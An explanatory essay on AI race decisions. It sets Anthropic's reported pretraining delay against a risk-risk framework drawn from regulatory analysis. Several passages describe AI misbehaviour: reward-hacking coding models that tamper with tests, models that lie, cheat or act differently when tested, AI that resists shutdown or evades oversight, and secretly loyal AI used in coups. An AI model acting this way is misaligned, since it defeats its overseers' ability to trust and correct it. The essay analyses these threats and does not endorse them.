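# Weighing Misalignment Against Authoritarian Capture in AI Race Decisions

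## The decision and the two risks

An AI race decision is a choice about how fast to develop advanced artificial intelligence while a rival develops it too. Moving faster may keep a democracy ahead of an authoritarian state that would use the technology to dominate other countries, but it may also leave too little time to make sure people can control the systems they build. Many people who worry about either outcome think it could be permanent, so they do not count on fixing mistakes afterwards.

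### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, faced the choice in November 2026. It had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model that month. Frontier models are those at the leading edge of what AI can do, and pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks.

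Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, so a thief who copies them has the model. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance capabilities to projects that include alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026). The company also set itself a 14-day waiting period before using any new model to help improve later ones, according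 to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

Amodei thinks that AI developers should slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the next sentence, he says that developers need to slow down enough to get through the current period safely. He took both risks seriously and settled on a delay of six weeks.

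Anthropic risked fairly little with this pause. Its shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A delay of a year, or one that binds every developer in a country, risks much more.

### Who decides, and what they decide

Racing means developing AI faster, or with fewer precautions, than one would without a rival. Slowing means accepting a delay or adding precautions for the sake of safety while the rival carries on. The two are measured against different baselines, so a developer can do both at once. Anthropic slowed relative to its own November schedule, but it may still be racing, because competition presumably made that schedule tighter. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would do without rivals.

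A company controls its own training runs, staff and release dates. It can race by starting a run before its safety team is ready or by cutting a test short, and it can slow down as Anthropic did. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, faced a similar situation in August 2026, when it found that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks and brought in new safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But some of a company's rivals are in the same country. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI does not, Anthropic may lose customers without the United States losing any ground to China.

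A national government decides for all the developers on its territory. Racing might mean lifting regulation or paying for a crash programme. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that recommendation as a sign of how far the idea of a race has taken hold in America. Slowing might mean legal limits. Amodei's outline for legislation, for example, includes testing, auditors, outside evaluators embedded in each company, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Unlike companies, governments can also try to hold the rival back, as America does with export controls on advanced chips. A government can use such controls whether it races or slows at home.

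A coalition of democracies could also agree on a common pace, but it would still have a rival in China. If China joined a pause, it would gain no advantage from it, provided each side could check on the other. On December 6, Amodei said he supports a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He put the chance of China joining at "very low", then added "but we should try", in a post quoted in AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). China had already called the American industry's appeals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026).

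The same man favours a unilateral delay for his company and opposes a unilateral pause for his country. These positions are consistent because the delay and the pause differ in length and in who gains from the lost time.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Developers shape a modern model's goals through training rather than programming them line by line, and Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this training goes wrong.

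Alignment is difficult partly because developers reward the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the developer scores a system's attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. Alignment is also difficult because developers can see what a system does but mostly cannot see why. Many different goals produce the same good behaviour during training, and the differences may show only when the system meets a new situation. Testing has limited value because frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

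In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a moderate view of how misaligned current models are. He grants that models lie, disobey instructions and cheat on their tasks, but says these failures are related to the task. A model may satisfy the letter of a request and ignore its spirit, or pursue the request so eagerly that it ignores common sense. Models generally do not, he says, pretend to do one job while secretly working towards an unrelated goal of their own. He calls this pattern "bounded misalignment", and he does not rule out that something worse will emerge as models grow more capable.

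Loss of control is the catastrophe that people fear from misalignment, in which humans can no longer correct or stop powerful AI. According to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and connects it with abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. Misalignment is a property of a system, and companies tolerate plenty of it today because they can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves. Loss of control begins when those remedies stop working.

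The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expects loss of control to emerge gradually and grades it by levels, with "corrective measures ineffective" at level five. Rendall and colleagues worry mainly about an AI that harms people without malice, as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources that people need. Such an AI would have reason to resist being switched off, since that would defeat almost any goal it had. The most extreme outcome is human extinction.

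Much of this concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. It is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The step might be short, because an AGI could do AI research and produce a better AI researcher, which could then repeat the process. If this "intelligence explosion" happens, a small national lead could grow into an overwhelming one, and a flaw in one model's goals could pass to its successors before anyone noticed. Anthropic's 14-day wait slows this process modestly.

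In September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, websites and reports (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). A federal document that uses either term may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

### Authoritarian capture, abroad and at home

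Authoritarian capture means that a government or small group uses advanced AI to hold power without accountability. In the familiar form, a foreign autocracy becomes the dominant power by building the strongest AI first or by adopting it faster in its army and economy. Barak thinks a world under Chinese dominance would not be free unless China's regime changed, and he wants the United States and its allies to keep their edge.

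The other form starts inside a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how this could happen. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Replacing these people with AI systems that obey a single person would remove that check. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state who insisted on it. They might instead be secretly loyal. A company's chief executive could, for instance, tell the firm's AI systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would build it into the one after, until it reached the systems that run the armed forces. Or a few people might keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack their way to power. Forethought considers the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military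 officials the most likely plotters. All of these scenarios assume AI well beyond the systems of 2025.

If rapid progress gives the leading country extreme dominance over all others, whoever seizes power there in a coup could go on to control the rest of the world.

The prospect of lock-in makes either form worse than past dictatorships. Lock-in is a state of affairs that technology makes so durable that later generations cannot change it. Dictators have grown old, lost the support of their generals or run out of money. Forethought suggests that rulers with advanced AI could stay in power indefinitely, because their systems would keep preserving and pursuing their goals far into the future. Loss of control could also lead to lock-in, with AI in the place of the ruler.

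The race argument usually mentions only the foreign form of authoritarian capture. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays set out a well-known version of it, feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, and urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Proponents of the race argument probably overlook this domestic risk because they compare countries, treat each as a single actor, and assume that a democracy that wins will remain a democracy. Awkwardly, prominent proponents include officials and AI executives, who are also on Forethought's list of likely plotters. Barak, who works in the industry, is an exception. He treats the concentration of power at home and a global shift towards autocracy as separate dangers, and warns that a remedy for one danger can worsen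 another.

### The trade, and the risk of war

In the simplest version of the trade-off, racing makes it less likely that a foreign autocracy reaches decisive AI first, but more likely that whoever gets there loses control of it. Slowing down does the reverse. The claims about each risk are causal, and either could be wrong or describe only a small effect.

Domestic capture is hard to place on either side of the decision, because a race that keeps a foreign autocracy at bay could also help a faction at home seize power. Forethought judges a coup significantly more likely when a single project is far ahead of everyone else, and it expects military competition to rush autonomous weapons into service without adequate safeguards. Capture could also lead to a misalignment catastrophe if plotters seized power with secretly misaligned AI systems that later took over from them.

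The two-sided picture leaves out the risk of war between the rivals, which Rendall and colleagues weigh equally with losing the race and losing control. Automated weapons would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might believe they could win. A state that saw its rival on the brink of superintelligence might also attack before it fell hopelessly behind, as states have done when they feared other shifts in power. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the obvious flash point. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in the magazine Foreign Affairs, adds that American technology controls could push a cornered China to look for leverage there, and that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning the race would look like. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that the race would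 lead to war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. Still, a policy that lowers the other risks by provoking a war would not clearly make anyone safer.

In December 2026, American companies lead the AI race and China is the main challenger. Both Washington and the developers now publicly discuss the danger. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, in a letter endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House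 Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology.

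## How regulators weigh one risk against another

Safety regulators have long faced smaller versions of this choice, because a rule that prevents one kind of death can cause another. The standard analysis is *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), edited by John Graham, a policy analyst then at Harvard, and Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke. Its case studies include drinking water, pesticides, fuel economy and elderly drivers. Few of these dangers are nearly as large as those from AI, but the questions Graham and Wiener ask about them also apply to AI.

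### Target risks and countervailing risks

The target risk is the risk that policymakers set out to reduce. A countervailing risk is one that their policy creates or raises while reducing the target risk. If a government races to prevent foreign authoritarian capture, then capture is the target risk and loss of control is a countervailing risk. If it slows down to prevent loss of control, the labels are reversed. The labels depend on what the government set out to do, not on which risk is larger.

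A countervailing risk is a new risk created by an effort to reduce another one, which makes it different from a cost. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) explains the difference with a hospital. Doctors who treat one patient have less time and medicine for the others, which is a cost. But a drug can also harm the patient who takes it, even if drugs are free and unlimited. Doctors call this harm iatrogenic because the care itself causes it. When an AI company slows down, the revenue it gives up is a cost, while the chance that a foreign rival pulls ahead is a countervailing risk. A subsidy could replace the revenue without reducing that risk.

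Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of their book, sets out the four resulting types.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

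Airbags illustrate the top row. A driver's airbag saves many drivers in crashes and kills a few, which is an offset. A passenger's airbag saves mostly adults but has killed children, so it transfers some of the risk of dying in a crash from adults to children. The flame retardant Tris, which manufacturers once put in children's pyjamas, is an example of substitution. It protected children from burns but raised their risk of some cancers. A ban on asbestos could cause a transformation. Fewer people would get cancer from the fibres, but more motorists might die in crashes because asbestos was an excellent lining for brake pads.

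How to classify the AI race depends on how bad Chinese dominance would be. If the choice is between a permanent global dictatorship and a permanent loss of control over AI, everyone on Earth is exposed to both, and racing substitutes one harm for the other. But Chinese dominance might be milder than that, and would then matter most to people who now live in democracies. In that case, racing would protect those people partly by exposing everyone else, including the Chinese public, to a greater risk of losing control of AI. That is closer to a transformation, and it raises a question of fairness as well as of how large the risks are.

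### The airbag case and the risk protection frontier

Wiener cites 1997 figures from federal regulators showing that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers since their introduction in the 1980s. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Driver-side airbags therefore saved about 79 people for each person they killed, and passenger-side airbags saved about five.

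A graph can show the tradeoff, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. For the passenger's airbag, these are roughly the safety of adults in a crash and the safety of children from the airbag. The risk protection frontier is the curve that joins the best combinations a society can achieve with its existing technology and resources. Engineers can move along the curve by making the airbag inflate less forcefully, so that it kills fewer children but also saves fewer adults.

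Wiener's rule for choosing among the options is to maximise

ΔTR − ΔCR,

where ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk and ΔCR is the increase in the countervailing risk, both as positive numbers in the same unit. If the unit is deaths, the driver's airbag scores 1,500 − 19 = 1,481 and the passenger's airbag scores 164 − 32 = 132.

Both scores are positive, so both airbags do more good than harm. Wiener considers this test necessary but too weak, because a different airbag might do better. If a gentler passenger airbag would have saved 150 people and killed 10 children, its score would be 140, and regulators should prefer it. If it would have saved only 130 people and killed the same number of children, its score would be 120, and they should keep the forceful one, at least if deaths are all that matters. Wiener also rejects two popular rules. "First, do no harm" would forbid both airbags,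 along with nearly every medical treatment. The opposite rule is to ignore side effects and let other agencies deal with them. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended a version of this in 1959, arguing that nobody can analyse everything. Wiener replies that a side effect may be larger than the benefit, which regulators can't know unless they examine it.

Whether a risk is acceptable therefore depends on the alternatives as well as its size. In a 1980 case about benzene, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that some risks are plainly acceptable and others plainly unacceptable, and contrasted a one-in-a-billion chance of death with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Wiener thinks Stevens was wrong. A surgeon may reasonably accept a high risk of death when removing a brain tumour, but even mild nausea can be too much from a headache pill. By the same reasoning, someone who says a 5% chance of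 losing control of AI is intolerable still needs to say what the alternative is and how dangerous it would be.

Moving the whole curve outwards is better than choosing any point on it. Graham and Wiener call this a risk-superior move because it reduces both risks at once. For airbags, Wiener's *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020) gives the solution of putting children in the back seat and building airbags that adjust to whoever is sitting in front of them. Surgery provides another example. Amputation saved people from gangrene but often killed them by infection. At one hospital that the surgeon Joseph Lister studied, antiseptics cut the death rate from infection after amputation from 45% to 15%. English surgeons took about two decades to adopt his methods, partly because they disliked hearing that their incisions caused harm.

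Risk-superior moves take time and money to find, and they do not end the need for trade-offs. Lister's antiseptics damaged patients' tissue, so he spent years looking for gentler ones. A safety technique that made AI easier to control without slowing it down would be a risk-superior move in the AI race, but people who must decide before it exists still have to choose how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other.

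### Putting unlike harms on one scale

Subtracting ΔCR from ΔTR is easy when both are measured in deaths from car crashes. When the harms differ, regulators need a common unit, and their choice of unit can determine the result.

Drinking water is the classic case. Chlorine kills the microbes that cause cholera and other infections, but it reacts with organic matter to form by-products that may cause cancer. Alternatives such as ozone appear less carcinogenic but, Wiener writes, less effective against microbes. The table below uses invented numbers for a large city. It assumes that infection shortens the average victim's life by 40 years, since many victims are young, and that cancer shortens it by 15.

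| Yearly toll | Infection deaths | Cancer deaths | Total deaths | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chlorine** | 2 | 12 | 14 | 260 |
| **Alternative** | 8 | 4 | 12 | 380 |

The alternative results in two fewer deaths than chlorine, but chlorine results in 120 fewer lost life-years, so the better option depends on which measure regulators use. The kind of death may also matter. Wiener cites survey evidence that people prefer death from acute injury to death from cancer by a factor of about two. If regulators counted each year lost to cancer twice, both options would come to 440 weighted life-years. Regulators could therefore disagree about what to do even with perfect data on the city's water.

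In practice, the evidence seems to favour chlorine more strongly than these numbers do. According to Esty, the chapter on water in *Risk vs. Risk*, by Susan Putnam and Wiener, concludes that cutting chlorination would lower cancer risk, but the extra disease would probably overwhelm the gain.

Counting life-years has its critics. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, Risk-Risk Analysis, and Other ‘Cost-Benefit Cousins’* asks whether lives should count equally or by the victim's age, and whether analysts should adjust years of life for their quality. It objects that technical methods quietly settle these moral questions, which the public and Congress should debate. This is a good reason to state the unit openly and show the result in more than one, but regulators still have to choose, just as a city has to decide what, if anything, to put in its water.

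Regulators who also want to compare deaths with money use the value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people will pay to avoid small risks of dying, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer such amounts from surveys and from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. US agencies have used values of roughly $10 million.

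Sometimes analysts can put a number on one side of the comparison but not on the other. They can then use break-even analysis, which asks how large the unknown quantity would have to be for the policy to be worthwhile. Suppose an airport security rule costs $100 million a year, and a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. Nobody knows how much the rule reduces the chance of an attack, but the break-even point is simple to find:

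$100 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.01.

The rule's benefits cover its costs if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by at least one percentage point. If experts think the chance was only one in a thousand without the rule, it cannot achieve that reduction, so its costs exceed its benefits. If the experts cannot agree, they know which number they disagree about. Applied to AI, this break-even method shows how many times worse one outcome must be than the other for racing and slowing to have equal expected loss.

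### What else regulators weigh

Expected deaths are only part of the comparison. Wiener's 2020 list of relevant attributes also includes uncertainty, the type of harm, its timing and how fairly it is distributed.

Uncertainty is the hardest of these to handle well. Regulators often use cautious assumptions about the target risk, for instance by relying on the most sensitive test animal. But if they exaggerate the danger of a chemical and take the danger of its replacement at face value, they may choose the more harmful product. Wiener recommends treating both risks evenhandedly. This matters for AI because both sides of the race debate appeal to caution. One side warns against taking chances with systems we do not understand, and the other against relying on the Chinese government's restraint. Each assumes the worst case for one risk and something closer to the average case for the other.

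Timing matters because an infection may kill within days while a cancer takes decades, during which doctors may find a cure. Economists usually discount later harms for this and other reasons. Distribution matters because a policy may help some people and harm others. For example, airbags killed children who had not chosen to sit in front of them.

Wiener does not list reversibility by name, but it affects how much harm an error does. If a city reduces chlorination and infections rise, it can restore the chlorine and limit the harm to a few months' worth, though it cannot undo the deaths. An irreversible decision removes that option. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait if waiting brings information, but a weak one if a rival uses the time to gain permanent control, because waiting is then irreversible too.

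### How the comparison entered American law

Presidents made the first general demand for such comparisons. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept the main idea (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, 2026). The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews the agencies' analyses.

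Courts pushed agencies to consider side effects. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos products, partly because the agency had not properly studied whether cars with other brake linings would crash more often. Legal scholars still disagree about the decision. Masur and Posner defend it, arguing that the agency's cost-benefit analysis was seriously defective.

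Fuel economy rules raised the same problem. Strict standards can make large cars more expensive, so some people buy smaller cars or keep driving old ones, and both may be more dangerous in a crash. Rascoff and Revesz recount in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that another appeals court found the highway safety agency had not adequately considered this risk.

A 1999 case concerned ground-level ozone, which damages lungs but also blocks some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The EPA argued that the Clean Air Act allowed it to consider only the damage. Judge Stephen Williams found it "bizarre" that a health law would make the agency ignore a substance's health benefits, and the court told the EPA to consider them. In its proposed response in 2001, the agency concluded that the lost protection from sunlight was negligible compared with the benefits of cleaner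 air. Some economists disputed its analysis, but the case illustrates how a countervailing risk can be real and still too small to change a decision.

Another part of that litigation reached the Supreme Court as *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The Court held that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets air quality standards. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but wrote separately that the agency may consider whether a standard would cause more harm to health than it prevents. His opinion did not bind lower courts, though Rascoff and Revesz saw it as a sign of how far the method had spread.

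In 2003 the budget office, where Graham by then ran regulatory review, put the requirement into Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis. The circular covers both countervailing risks and beneficial side effects, and recommends break-even analysis when agencies cannot quantify something important. The Biden administration published a revised version in November 2023. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 with an order that also required agencies to cut ten rules for each new one (E&E News, *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*). *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reports that the 2003 version is therefore back in force, and that agencies often fail to comply with it.

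The requirement still exists in 2026 but has lost much of its force. Fraas and colleagues note that Trump left Clinton's order in place but told agencies to skip the usual analysis when repealing rules they consider unlawful. In January 2026 the EPA issued limits on pollution from gas turbines without putting a monetary value on the health benefits, because it considered the estimates too uncertain, though it still gave figures for the costs and savings to business. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, Farber (2026) accuses agencies of overlooking key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. According to Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, two tax specialists argued in November that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from the requirement.

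The turbine rule shows what can go wrong when only one side of a comparison has numbers. Uncertain benefits can easily be mistaken for zero in a table beside precise costs. Discussions of AI have a similar imbalance, since a company can measure the revenue it loses in a six-week delay far more easily than the risk it avoids.

### The missing benefits

Regulations can also have good side effects, called ancillary benefits, which are the opposite of countervailing risks. Regulators tightened limits on carbon monoxide from cars to make the air cleaner, but the limits also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and from suicides using exhaust fumes.

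Rascoff and Revesz argued in 2002 that risk trade-off analysis counts the harmful side effects of regulation and leaves out the beneficial ones, so it makes regulation look worse than it is. They thought institutions made this bias worse. Agencies tend to overlook both kinds of side effect. White House reviewers and companies that sue then point out the harmful ones, but nobody has as strong a reason to point out the beneficial ones.

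Wiener replied in 2020 that the 1995 book had already called for counting "both countervailing harms and co-benefits", another name for ancillary benefits. That is fair as far as it goes. But his own 1998 formula, ΔTR − ΔCR, has no term for them, and an analyst who followed it literally would make exactly the mistake that Rascoff and Revesz describe. The full version is

ΔTR + ΔAB − ΔCR,

where ΔAB is the ancillary benefit. Graham and Wiener had also defended paying more attention to harms, with an argument about political incentives that Rascoff and Revesz reject. Presumably an agency will advertise the good side effects of its own rule without any prompting. That may be true of some agencies, but it hardly justifies leaving a term out of the sum.

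Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, in *Co-benefits and regulatory impact analysis*, looked at all major Clean Air Act rules that the EPA issued from 1997 to 2019. Co-benefits were pivotal to the net-benefit calculation in nearly half of the cases. Most of the co-benefits came from reductions in fine particles.

Critics suspect that regulators use co-benefits, the gains from reducing risks a rule doesn't target, to justify rules that would otherwise fail. A speaker in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Re-Considering Co-Benefits in Environmental Regulation* cites a rule on mercury from power plants, which the EPA expected to cost $9.6 billion a year and to bring only $4 million to $6 million in quantifiable benefits from lower mercury. The speaker complains that regulators count co-benefits, such as those from reducing fine particles, even when they could easily have achieved them more cheaply.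 This is a strong argument for comparing the rule with a cheaper one aimed directly at fine particles, but a weak one for ignoring the particles, since people benefit from avoiding lung disease whichever rule prevents it.

Better security for Anthropic's model weights would make it harder for an authoritarian state to catch up by stealing them, so it should count in favour of the company's delay to a training run, alongside any gain in alignment. But Anthropic could perhaps secure its weights without the delay, in which case the delay deserves less credit for the improved security.

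### Why agencies overlook side effects

Graham and Wiener wanted to explain why capable, well-meaning officials keep missing countervailing risks. Wiener found a clue in studies of hospitals. Harvard researchers examined more than 30,000 patient records in New York State and found that in 3.7% of hospital stays, the care itself injured the patient. About 72% of these injuries were not due to a doctor's error. Many came from gaps in how hospitals were run, and other studies found that specialists often failed to share information. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug without knowing about an allergy that a colleague had recorded.

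Governments divide their work in the same way. The EPA handles asbestos exposure, and the highway safety agency handles crashes. An EPA official who prevents a cancer has done the job well, while an extra road death is counted in another agency's statistics. Wiener sees some sense in specialisation, because an agency with one mission learns more about its subject at a lower cost. But the agency has little reason to look beyond that subject, and the congressional committees that write its mandate are just as specialised. The people who bear the side effects may have no say in the process.

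Lindblom believed this would resolve itself because every important interest would have an agency to look after it. Wiener disagrees, since diffuse and powerless groups often have none. He proposes that the White House and Congress act like family doctors, who send patients to specialists but keep track of their overall health. Esty finds the advice to "treat the whole patient" too abstract to be useful and prefers Breyer's idea of a small, expert group with authority over several agencies.

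The AI race has the same division of labour. Defence officials will get the blame if China overtakes the United States, while a government AI safety institute will get it if a model it tested escapes control. We should expect each to underrate the other's risk, even if everyone involved is honest. A White House office could at best settle the trade-off for one country, and nobody has the job of weighing both risks for the whole world.

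### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Regulators had counts of the children killed by airbags because airbags were already in cars. There are no past losses of control over superintelligence to count, so any value of ΔTR or ΔCR for an AI race has to come from models, expert judgement and loosely similar cases. Calculating with these inputs does not make them more reliable.

Regulators can also usually learn from their mistakes. They notice a side effect, study it and eventually develop a better safeguard, such as a smarter airbag. Wiener says that this fails for existential risks, those that might end all life or civilisation, because they are too rare to provide experience and too devastating to learn from afterwards. He adds that they may be too large to move people, who feel more for one identified victim than for billions. He concludes that the case for precaution in advance is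 strongest for these risks, but that the precautions may themselves create catastrophic risks, which also need assessing. In an AI race, pointing to the possible catastrophe from one choice therefore cannot settle the question, because the alternative could also lead to catastrophe.

The value of a statistical life is not suited to weighing human extinction against permanent dictatorship either. At $10 million each, the lives of 8 billion people would be worth $80 quadrillion, or several hundred times the world's yearly economic output. Nobody could pay that, so it is not an ordinary price. The value is based on what people will pay to avoid a small extra chance of dying in a world that carries on without them, so it doesn't measure the value of the world carrying on, or how bad it would be for everyone to live under a permanent dictatorship.

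Maximising expected benefits minus harms also makes more sense for a regulator than for a civilisation facing a single irreversible gamble. An agency that issues hundreds of rules can expect its good and bad luck to roughly cancel out, but a civilisation that loses such a gamble has no chance to recover. Maximising expected value may still be right in that case, but the justification can't be that luck averages out over many decisions.

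Finally, an AI race has an opponent, a rival government that may study American plans and change its own in advance. Drivers respond to safety rules too (some critics of seat belt laws claim that people who buckle up drive faster), but they do not study the highway agency's plans and adjust beforehand. If America slows down, the added risk of authoritarian capture depends on whether China also slows down, takes the lead, or was never racing as hard as Americans feared.

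## The case for racing and the case against it

The case for racing depends largely on what the rival would do. Leopold Aschenbrenner made it in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Dario Amodei has since made a more cautious version in two essays, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Their arguments share four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it decisive power over everyone else.
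2. An autocracy with that power would use it to dominate other countries.
3. Autocracies will keep developing AI even if democracies stop.
4. Moving fast will keep the democracies ahead.

Therefore, the argument goes, democracies should move fast.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises, because none of them covers loss of control. Someone could accept all four and still think racing is too dangerous. The argument needs a fifth premise, that racing reduces the danger of authoritarian capture by more than it increases other dangers. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) finds a similar hidden assumption in the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for giving up safety rules to win the race. Its supporters assume that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

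### Decisive power

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition and the Iraqi army had similar numbers of troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had. He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch.

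Amodei agrees about the stakes. He describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in June he compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

Reaching AGI first may not be enough to overwhelm rivals, however. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might overwhelm a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country that falls behind could also stay close by stealing the leader's model weights, training its own models on the leader's outputs, or sabotaging the leader's data centres. The leader would also have to manufacture the weapons its AI designs, and robotics has improved more slowly than software. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces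 in ways even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

These objections are convincing for a lead of a few months at the current pace. They are weaker if AI begins to build better AI, since a few months might then separate level 15 from level 30. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country is most likely to lose control of its systems during an intelligence explosion, and that it gains no advantage from AI it can't control.

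If a slightly better model wouldn't let either America or China dominate the other, a democracy has less to gain from winning the race and risks less by slowing down. Amodei says that even with a balance of power, the world could divide into blocs whose rulers use AI to repress their own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. That is a serious worry, but better American models would make people in China freer only if they gave democracies enough power to force changes there, and the critics doubt anyone can achieve that kind of dominance.

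### What an autocracy would do

Aschenbrenner admits he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He infers the danger partly from the party's record, including its detention of a million Uyghurs and its threats against Taiwan, and partly from the power that superintelligence would give any dictator.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, points out that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people. Other countries should ask whether it is aggressive beyond its borders. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The reply identifies a real gap in the argument, because the camps in Xinjiang are not evidence of a plan for world conquest. But Taiwan has good reason to consider China aggressive. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese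 exports of surveillance technology already help autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. A government may also use overwhelming power once it has it, even if it never planned to.

This last point applies to democracies too. Aschenbrenner writes that "anyone" would find the temptation difficult to resist, and hopes that the American constitution would hold. Amodei worries about this more. His January list of those most likely to misuse AI to seize power ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth. He shares Forethought's fear of a handful of people commanding an automated army, and in June he suggested that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch. So even by the reasoning of those who favor racing, a democratic victory is safe only if domestic checks on power survive the race.

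Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he prefers democracy because free societies can correct their errors. This is a good argument against a permanent dictatorship and an equally good one against losing control of AI, since people could not correct the errors of a system they could not stop.

### Whether the rival would stop

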